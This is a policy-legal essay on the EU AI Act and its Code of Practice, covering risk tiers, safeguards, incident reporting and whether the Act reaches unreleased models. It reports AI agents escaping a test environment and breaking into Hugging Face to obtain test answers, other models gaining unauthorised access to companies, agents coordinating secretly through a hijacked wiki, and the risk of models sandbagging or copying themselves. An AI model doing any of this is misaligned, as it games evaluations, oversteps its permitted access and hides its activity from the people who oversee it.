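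The laboratory must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples it must draw on include discrimination, privacy and concentration of power. This is a stronger requirement than in the third draft, which left rights for "potential consideration". But the laboratory can still conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, on the grounds that weaker models discriminate too. It cannot exclude any of the four specified risks on those grounds.

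For each risk, the AI laboratory writes scenarios of how harm could happen and tests whether the model could do what each scenario requires of it. To study biological risk, it might ask one group of novices to plan laboratory work with the model's help and another with only a search engine. The difference between the groups' results shows how much more the model helps than a search engine does.

A poor result can mean that a model is harmless or that the testers did not try hard enough. Testers therefore have to match the skill and tools of the people who might misuse the model. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms because it has detected the test. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. The laboratory then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, but it may use words such as "moderate" rather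 than numbers.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the laboratory defines "risk tiers", which are measurable levels of capability. For biology, it might define tier 1 as explaining what is in textbooks, tier 2 as helping novices through steps they would otherwise fail, and tier 3 as helping experts to make a known pathogen more dangerous. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can do. The laboratory explains how it uses the tiers to make its decision and adds a safety margin, because users may later get the model to do more than the testers did.

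A laboratory may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If the tests put the model in tier 2, and the laboratory's framework accepts tier 2 only with strong safeguards, the laboratory has to add them and repeat the assessment, or hold the model back. The Code does not specify where tier 2 begins or which risks are too great, so a less cautious laboratory could define its tiers to keep the same model in tier 1.

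**Safeguards and security.** The laboratory must have safeguards that hold up against people who try to defeat them. It might filter the model's answers, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or give early access only to vetted customers. It must also protect the model's parameters from theft, including by its own staff, and from any attempt by the model to copy itself elsewhere. It must plan for outside attacks by roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. These security duties do not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download.

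The security part is much more like a technical standard than the rest of the Code. It calls for an inventory of every device that stores the model's parameters, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and background checks on people with access. A signatory may use another method if it achieves the same objective. The drafters could be this precise because computer security is an older field than AI model testing.

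By the day it releases a model, the laboratory sends the AI Office a Model Report justifying that decision. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what could make that explanation wrong. It describes the safeguards and their limits, and contains the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also describes how the model should behave, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse and the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) analyses this description.

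The laboratory can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends a shorter one and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. For its most capable models, the laboratory normally updates the report at least every six months. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office within set deadlines.

Independent evaluators must test the model too, and they may not depend on the laboratory financially. The laboratory can skip this outside test if the model is no more capable or risky than an earlier "safe reference model", or if it searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it must treat the lack of an outside test as an extra source of uncertainty.

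After release, the laboratory gives some outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. This matters because evaluators who need a company's permission to publish are of limited use to anyone but the company.

Under the Code, a senior executive at the lab should monitor systemic risk without also running research or product development. This provision was apparently still unclear in October 2026. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets it through its wording, context and purpose, much as a lawyer would read a statute, and adds a checklist for companies.

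### What a signature is worth

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories that follow the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in other ways. The news service MLex reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

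Signing the Code shows only that a company has promised to follow it. A company that keeps the promise is still not guaranteed to comply with the Act, since the safety chapter states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Under the Act, a model provider gets a presumption of conformity only by following a harmonised standard or common specifications issued by the Commission. The Code creates no such presumption, so the AI Office can still examine whether the company's measures are good enough. In practice, the Commission might find it awkward to punish a company for following a code that the Commission had approved.

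The Code still carries more weight than earlier promises by AI companies. The European think tank interface (2025) contrasts it with the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The Code is tied to a binding law, so a company that signs it and does nothing can be fined under the Act.

Model providers do not yet have a harmonised standard, and the seven main drafts at CEN and CENELEC are for high-risk systems. The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, is the nearest thing to a standards committee for models. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the taskforce first met at the end of January 2026 to coordinate guidance, technical developments and research. Its work could become the basis of a standard. Under the Code, signatories may also be able to rely on international standards that cover the same matters.

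### Who has signed

The first signatories on 1 August 2025 included 26 companies, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The Commission's September 2026 list has 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The total is a poor measure of the Code's reach because the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

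Meta declined to sign in 2025 and was still not on the list in September 2026. xAI has still signed only the safety chapter. The list contains no major Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba.

These companies have the same legal duties as the signatories. They must show the Commission that they comply through "alternative adequate means", which xAI must do for transparency and copyright. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the differences. Meta will therefore probably have to answer many of the same questions as the signatories, even though it rejected the Code. Its refusal shows that American companies could choose not to sign, although the alternative may be more work. This contradicts the US administration's accusation, reported by Bertuzzi, that the Commission was forcing them to sign.

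### The Code beside conformity assessment

The Code looks lenient compared with the procedure for the X-ray software, which needs a notified body's approval, but less clearly so compared with the procedure for the CV-screening tool.

| | Model under the Code | CV-screening tool | X-ray software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | The provider, which must justify it to the AI Office | The provider, with help from standards once they exist | The provider, but a notified body can disagree |
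| Who checks before sale | The provider and usually outside evaluators | The provider | A notified body |
| Is approval necessary before sale? | No | No | Yes, in the form of a certificate |
| What the regulator receives without asking | The full framework and Model Report | A database entry | No entry in the AI Act's database |
| What the public sees | Summaries of the framework and report, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | A database entry, the declaration of conformity and the CE marking | The CE marking with the notified body's number |
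| What gives a presumption of conformity | A harmonised standard or common specifications, but not the Code | A harmonised standard or common specifications | A harmonised standard or common specifications |

The Code is stricter than the product rules in two respects. The laboratory must send its reasoning to the AI Office by the time it releases the model, while the software firm can keep its technical file to itself until an authority requests it. Outside evaluators will also usually have tested the laboratory's model, whereas nobody outside the firm has to test the CV tool.

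The Code is weaker on the standard used for checks. A notified body can refuse a certificate, but an evaluator of the laboratory's model can only report its findings, and the laboratory then decides whether to proceed. Harmonised standards should eventually give the CV tool's maker some measurable criteria that it did not write, whereas the laboratory writes its own criteria and may change them if it explains why.

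The public also learns less about the model, because the laboratory has to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive information. Some details are kept secret for good reason, such as which questions get past a safeguard. It is harder to see why the definitions of the risk tiers should be secret, since publishing them would let outsiders compare companies.

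### How companies' frameworks measure up

The most detailed study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies wrote after their promises in Seoul. It used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a company could score from 0%, if its framework never mentioned the matter, to 100%. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed the results.

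Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The study's "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by copying the best performer on each criterion, was 54%.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance inside the company | 20% | 75% |

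Companies scored poorly on several things that the Code now requires. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. None scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero.

Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark, and only some of the criteria resemble the Code's provisions, so the scores do not measure compliance with the Code. They read only the frameworks, which means a careful company could score worse than a careless one that writes more. For Anthropic, they assessed the framework of May 2025, not the separate compliance framework it published in December. Their own organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

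Companies have since written new documents with the law in mind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, covers the Code's four specified risks as well as model reporting, security and incidents. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. The Code has thus affected what OpenAI writes down, but the new framework is little evidence of whether the Code has changed how OpenAI tests or releases models.

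The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks as EU and US deadlines approached, but some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute reported safety framework grades from B- to F, with a median of D.

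*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that Mistral and xAI received failing grades overall, although Mistral has signed the whole Code and xAI has signed the safety chapter. The reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at certain danger levels. The institute behind the grades campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone. Even so, the grades suggest that a signature was a poor guide to a company's practice before enforcement began.

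None of these studies evaluates the Model Reports. Companies do not have to publish them in full, so for now only the AI Office can compare them all.

### Whether companies should set their own limits

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it uses to enforce the law. A company decides what "safe" means, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing. These decisions shape the conclusion as much as the test results do, yet companies don't have to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these decisions visible without prescribing them.

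xAI's record shows what can go wrong. Stelling and colleagues report that its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework came out in August without them. Under the Code, xAI would have to define measurable tiers for cyber risk and give the AI Office reasons for any later change. This would make a quiet retreat harder. But xAI could still set the new tiers above what its models can do, and the AI Office would have no official figure with which to compare them.

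Companies can also weaken their limits together. Some of the twelve frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, so a danger seems smaller once another company has released a similar model. The Code partly guards against this by often requiring the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond "best practice", meaning what providers accept among themselves. A company therefore cannot justify its limits simply by pointing to its rivals, though someone still has to decide what the state of the art is.

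The main reply is that the science is too young for fixed limits. The Code describes the search for effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge". OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) argues that rules must stay flexible enough to adapt and gives cybersecurity as an example, because the same abilities help attackers and defenders. A standard from 2024 might have required a multiple-choice biology test that every leading model would now pass, and companies would have kept reporting the result after it had stopped measuring danger.

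OpenAI has an obvious interest in flexible rules, but the argument also has independent support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the effectiveness of companies' frameworks is uncertain and notes that the frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Aviation regulators have records of many flights and accidents, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks, so a legal limit of, say, one chance in a million per year would look precise but rest on guesswork.

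The SaferAI scores suggest that this reply is only partly right. In risk analysis, even a company that copied the best of its rivals would have scored only 39%, which is what one would expect if nobody yet had a good method. In governance, such a company would have scored 75%, while the median was 20%. A company does not need a mature science of AI risk to appoint an executive who can object to a release, or to have auditors check whether it followed its own framework. Because the field is young, the AI Office has good reason to leave the tiers open until there is better evidence, but it could already be strict about oversight inside companies.

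The reports could help settle how long to wait before setting a fixed limit. If several laboratories release models of similar ability, the AI Office can compare where each has set its tiers. If one company's limits are far looser than the others', much will depend on whether the AI Office can make the company tighten them. The AI Office could also ask two groups of outside evaluators to test the same model separately. If they regularly reached the same result, their method would be a good candidate for a harmonised standard. If they often disagreed, it would be too early to set a fixed limit, or for a company to claim confidently that its model was below one.

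The forecasts offer another test. Each company has to estimate in its framework when it will reach its next risk tier, and list in each Model Report the conditions that would undermine the report's conclusion. After a few years, the AI Office will be able to check how often companies reached a tier earlier than they predicted, and how often serious harm came from a risk they judged acceptable. It will also know whether any company delayed a model because of its own tiers. If none did while incidents increased, letting companies set their own limits would be hard to defend.

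## Whether the Act reaches a model before it is placed on the market

Signatories of the Code of Practice promise to assess a model's risks from the start of training. The Act itself may not bind them that early, because most of its duties depend on placing the model on the market. Before then, a laboratory may test a model for months and let its own staff use it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI's employees had for six months before the public did.

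Suppose the laboratory in the example trains a successor to its 400-billion-parameter model. It tests the new model's hacking skills in March, lets its engineers use the model to write code from April, and starts selling it in September. If the model attacks a hospital's computers in October, the laboratory clearly has duties under Article 55. Whether it already had them in March or April depends on a few provisions that legislators wrote for other situations.

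### The provisions on testing and internal use

Article 2(8), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" from the Act if it takes place before the model or system is placed on the market or put into service. *Putting into service* means the first use of a system for its intended purpose, including use by the company that made it. Other EU laws still apply during testing, and the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

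That exception does not seem to cover a model that has escaped from its test environment, because "real-world testing" has a narrower meaning. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes it as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval, to gather data and verify conformity. The software firm would be doing this if it tried out its CV tool on real applicants before selling it. The Act has detailed rules for such trials of high-risk systems, including a testing plan and a duty to report serious incidents, but no similar rules for models.

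A court could still decide that a test takes place in real-world conditions once it affects real computers, whatever the tester intended. That reading would serve the exception's purpose, which is presumably to protect outsiders, but it would stretch the definition a long way.

Recital 97 deals with internal use, and parts of it are in tension. In Mishcon de Reya's copy, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has placed the model on the market. The duties do not apply, however, if the provider uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but it also excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

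"Always" probably means only that the provider of a model with systemic risk cannot use the exemption for internal processes, because the word comes directly after that exemption. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) interprets the recital this way. On that reading, the laboratory places its model on the market in April if its engineers use it through an internal coding tool, because the tool is a system that the laboratory has put into service. The test in March would still be research.

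The recital also has limited legal force. A court can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override one, and the testing exemption is in an article.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market if the use either is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A laboratory that answered its customers' questions with an unreleased model would probably meet the first condition. It is harder to say whether a laboratory meets it by using a model to develop the next one, which nobody can buy yet.

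The Commission also made the broader claim to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties for models with systemic risk run from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. The Code takes the same approach, and its safety chapter expressly includes development before the model reaches the market.

This works well for a model that the laboratory eventually sells. If the laboratory did no risk assessment during training, the AI Office can object once the model is on sale. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market, so a model that never goes on sale may never be regulated under the Act. Pistillo similarly separates what a provider must do before releasing a model from whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company. The Code cannot close this gap because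 it is a way to meet the Act's duties and does not extend them.

### Four incidents

A real case raised these questions in 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), the agent gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials. Hugging Face had informed law enforcement but did not know who was behind the attack.

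Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had been measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block dangerous requests from customers. The models left their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* confirms that OpenAI notified the EU authorities over the summer.

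According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*, Anthropic reviewed its own tests within days of OpenAI's announcement and found that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Commission told MLex (2026) that it had been in contact with both companies, but it remains unclear whether Anthropic filed a formal report. Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a security test.

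In the third incident, which was stranger and less obviously harmful, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another in about 18,000 posts. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers discovered this and that OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew about it weeks before they said anything publicly.

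Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the AI Office about the wiki. TNW, citing Reuters, reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that a report had arrived but would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, dated 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report the incident. TNW's version is more convincing because it cites a named official discussing this report, whereas Euractiv mentions the wiki only in passing. Even so, a report sent in September about events in the spring would be hard to call prompt, unless OpenAI had only just learned of them.

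The fourth case concerned RubyGems, an online software registry. In September independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

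### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines for doing so. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, sets out these deadlines. Article 73 imposes a corresponding duty for high-risk systems, with similar deadlines, but the reports go to a different recipient.

| | Models with systemic risk (Article 55 and the Code) | High-risk systems (Article 73) |
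|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The national market surveillance authority |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, including breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |
| When the duty begins | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |

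In its first report, a laboratory that follows the Code gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, its own response and any recommendations to the authorities. If it does not know something yet, it has to record that. It updates the report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then sends a final report, including an analysis of the cause, within 60 days. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 and made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

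The five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, which matters most for the cases of 2026, comes from the Code. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition does not mention cyberattacks, so a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue that a break-in without lasting damage is not a serious incident. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot easily argue this because they have signed the Code.

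The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents, but it covers only Article 73 and expressly excludes the duty for models, so the uncertainty remains. Companies already have the duty for models, yet it is less well explained than the duty under the product rules, which has nothing to apply to before December 2027.

The wiki shows why the definition matters. TNW points out that nobody stole anything and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. Yet a regulator worried about loss of control would want to know that agents had coordinated for two months without their developer's approval.

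*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident more broadly, as an event that caused or could have caused harm. Under the Code, providers include data on near misses only as background, when they seem connected to a serious incident. BSA (2025), a software industry association, argued in a consultation response that reporting should stay focused on serious harms. This is reasonable for ordinary products, since authorities could receive thousands of trivial reports. The argument is much weaker for the few companies with the most advanced models, because the AI Office could read all their near-miss reports and would probably learn more from them than from waiting for a disaster.

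A broader definition would still leave companies in control of the information. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. GovAI adds that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. Outsiders discovered both the wiki and RubyGems incidents. A duty to report is of little use when the company has not noticed the incident or has decided that it was not serious.

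### Whether OpenAI had to report

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that it may not require reports of future ones. The duty to report this incident is easiest to establish from GPT-5.6 Sol's role in it. Article 2(8) exempts testing only before a model is placed on the market. If Sol was already on the EU market, as the contrast with the unreleased model implies, OpenAI was testing a model that the Act covered. Switching off the safeguards would not have made Sol a different model, because the Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model.

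The next incident may involve only unreleased models, which the Act may not cover. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, of the think tank cep, reads Article 2(8) as exempting testing before a model reaches the market and links the reporting duty to market access. On this reading, a laboratory testing an unreleased model has no duty to report what the model does, even if it breaks into a hospital's computer systems.

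Andrš argues that companies cannot assume the Act exempts what they keep in-house. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the most detailed case for this view. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use in the Union". For models it mentions only placing on the market, which seems to leave internal models out. But a model is of little use to engineers until it is connected to tools, a user interface and the company's code, which makes it part of a system. Under recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market too.

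Pistillo's second argument is less convincing. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for "use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. Since a company's internal work is commercial, Pistillo suggests a company might place a model on the market just by giving it to its own staff. Pistillo concedes this strains the natural meaning of the words. The reading would also leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service, which the legislators kept separate.

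A policy argument also supports the first route. If the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, a company's in-house tool for sorting invoices could be subject to more of the law than its most capable research agent.

| What the laboratory does with its new model | Narrow reading | Pistillo's reading | The Commission's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests it before anyone uses it for work | Not covered | Not covered | Duties run from the start of training, but the testing exemption may apply |
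| Lets engineers in the EU use it through a coding tool | Not covered | Covered | May be covered, depending on the case |
| Runs a service for customers on it | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |

Even on Pistillo's reading, the hacking test in the Hugging Face case would still fall under the exemption. The agent being tested is a system, but the company is not yet using it for its intended purpose. The exemption would not apply if OpenAI's researchers were already using the same model in their daily work, because the model would then have been in service before the test. Pistillo leaves open what "in the Union" requires, and a company might avoid the question altogether by giving the model only to staff in California.

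A company could also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems built and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". OpenAI could point to its phrase "research model" to make this argument. But under recital 25, in the AI Act Explorer, the Act still covers any other system that someone may use for research, so much of what a research department does falls outside the exemption.

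Pistillo bases the boundary on EU chemicals law, which separates scientific research from research aimed at products. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception would count as scientific research. A model that finds ways to use chips more efficiently would count as product research because it helps the company build its next product.

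The analogy is useful for judging purpose but poor for judging size because, as Pistillo acknowledges, the particle accelerator at CERN is plainly scientific and also enormous. Purpose is hard to judge too, since a discovery about how models learn may end up in a product a year later. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and includes attempts to stay within the Act's exemptions. Labelling a model "research" for as long as possible would be an obvious example.

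The Commission has not chosen between these readings. It told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, "might" amount to placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. This is more cautious than its 2024 text, which denied models with systemic risk the exemption for internal processes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts do not agree on what the AI Office can do about a model that its developer is still testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act could not create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that leaves a controlled environment. That is a good reason to want the Act to apply, but the exemption in Article 2(8) has no exception for such agents.

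As the Act is now written, the broader reading is better for internal use, at least when employees in the EU use the model. It follows from recital 97 and gives effect to the word "always". For the first tests of a new model, it is hard to argue that the exemption does not apply. OpenAI was therefore probably right to report the Hugging Face incident. Whether it had a duty to report the other three depends on which models were involved, whether they were already on the market or in internal use, and how much harm they did. The case for a duty is weakest for RubyGems if OpenAI's account is accurate, but fairly strong if the researchers' account is.

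### American laws with the opposite problem

Arnold and Llerena's article concerns the laws of California, New York and Illinois rather than the EU's Act. These laws define four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, while the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face incident meets all these conditions, and GovAI reports that California officials decided it did not meet the state's threshold.

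California's law expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, so it avoids the EU's question of whether the law applies before a model is placed on the market. But its harm threshold is so high that the year's best-known incident did not meet it. The EU's threshold is lower, at least for companies that follow the Code, but it is unclear when the Act's obligations begin. Adding the words "internal use" to the Act would therefore not guarantee better reporting.

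### Whether to amend the Act

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain soon how it reads the testing exemption. If the exemption covers a model that breaks out of a test, he told MLex, "the AI Act would need to be updated". He argues that the risk appears once the technology exists, not when the public gets access to it. He also thinks deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty".

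Arnold and Llerena's proposals for American law show what an extension might contain. Developers would have to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody was harmed. They would also report periodically on their unreleased models, which would reduce the pressure to rush an assessment just before a launch. After an incident, they could send a short notice first and the details once the problem was under control. Laboratories would not need permission to run experiments.

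Others would rather use the existing law. A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The MEP Brando Benifei told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. But the last power he listed, restricting or recalling models "placed on the EU market", does not cover a model that has never been on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested that regulators clarify which safety measures they can demand, possibly including a ban on internet access until a company has fixed the problem. Regulators could demand such measures for an unreleased model only if the Act applies to it.

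The first argument against an amendment is its effect on research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act already applies to more research than its drafters intended. Researchers often publish code and models alongside their papers on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which may make them liable under the Act. Narrowing the exemption would increase this risk for universities unless the change applied only to the largest models.

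A more serious objection is that duties triggered by testing could discourage testing. A laboratory can learn how dangerous its model is only by trying to make it behave dangerously, often with the safeguards off. If every bad result led to an investigation, a cautious lawyer might advise running fewer tests. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum testing requirements, so that a company gains nothing by avoiding tests. The law could also require a report only when a model affects something outside the test environment, for example when it reaches a real hospital's systems rather than hacking a simulated hospital.

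The Digital Omnibus took almost eight months from proposal to signature, even though most of it only postponed or trimmed existing duties. New duties for American laboratories would probably take longer. The Commission could revise its guidelines much sooner, for instance by stating that a model with systemic risk counts as placed on the market once employees in the EU start to work with it. But guidelines cannot remove an exemption in the Act, so covering the earliest tests would still require legislation.

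Liability law offers a partial alternative, because it gives a company a reason to contain its tests even when it has no duty to report them. Gori pointed out to Soares that under the EU's Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. If a model escaped, a court would have to decide whether to accept that argument alone or examine what the company did to prevent the escape. The threat of damages might make laboratories more careful, but it would not give the AI Office early warning.

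### What would settle the question

The Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted. A case could reach it if the Commission fined a provider over an unreleased model and the provider appealed, but that would take years. Until the Court rules, the Commission's reasons for acting or not acting will be the best guide to whether the Act covers such models.

If the Commission decides that OpenAI should have filed a report on the RubyGems incident, it will have to explain why the incident was serious and why the Act covered the models involved. If it closes the matter because the harm was too slight, it will leave the testing exemption unexamined. If it closes it because the models were not on the market, that will meet Lagodinsky's condition for amending the Act.

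Three facts would also narrow the dispute: whether anyone in the EU was using OpenAI's research model before the Hugging Face test, whether that model was already part of an internal system, and which models took over the wiki. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. If the answers show that a released model took part in every case, the AI Office could enforce the reporting duty without deciding what the exemption means. It would have to decide that if a model that its developer had only tested, and only in the United States, attacked a European hospital.

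## When a general-purpose model becomes part of a product

Suppose the software firm behind the CV-screening tool has twelve employees and rents the laboratory's 400-billion-parameter model, paying per job application. From 2 December 2027, the firm must declare, under its sole responsibility, that the whole tool meets the high-risk requirements. The laboratory has much of the information the firm needs to make that declaration.

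### What the laboratory has to hand over

Under Article 53 and Annex XII, the laboratory must give the firm documents that describe the model's uses, architecture and size, and how the laboratory obtained and curated its data. The European Commission does not list test results among the contents of these documents; those go into a separate file for the AI Office. The firm may therefore learn how the laboratory filtered its data, but not whether the model scores a CV differently when the name on it is changed.

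Article 25 fills part of this gap. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the maker of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. It could include the missing test results, but the article sets no minimum, and a firm of twelve has little bargaining power. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which would give the firm an official text to cite.

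The Act treats open models inconsistently. A laboratory that publishes a smaller model under a free and open-source licence can avoid the documentation duty in Article 53. But the Act's open-source exemption from the duty to sign written agreements does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the Act requires the laboratory to sign an agreement with every maker of a high-risk system that downloads its model, even though it has no way of knowing who they are.

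Many firms also use a model through a cloud platform and have no contract with its developer. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) considers whether the firm should collect information from every supplier separately, or each supplier should collect it from the one before and pass it on. Schnurr prefers the second arrangement because it follows existing contracts. Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the firm concerning the high-risk system, and let suppliers rule out high-risk uses unless they had in fact accepted those uses.

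That limit would protect a mapping service from duties towards a hiring tool it doesn't know about. It would also make the firm dependent on the platform's contract with the laboratory, and Article 25 barely covers suppliers' duties to each other. Large suppliers would benefit from a narrow duty, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series that included the paper.

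### What the firm must still prove

| Requirement | What the firm can do alone | What it needs from the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Check the CVs and hiring records it uses itself | Known gaps and bias tests for the model's training data |
| Accuracy | Test the finished tool on applications | Conditions in which the model performs badly |
| Robustness and security | Try known attacks on the tool | Weaknesses the laboratory has found, and repairs |
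| Logs | Record what goes into and comes out of the tool | Records from inside the laboratory's service |
| Incidents | Investigate its own product | Warnings about similar failures in other products |

The firm can measure the tool's performance without seeing inside the model. It could take 2,000 CVs with men's names, copy each one with a woman's name instead, and compare the scores. If the women's copies score four points lower on average, it could then give the same pairs to the model without the firm's instructions and ranking function. If the gap disappears, the firm's additions probably caused it.

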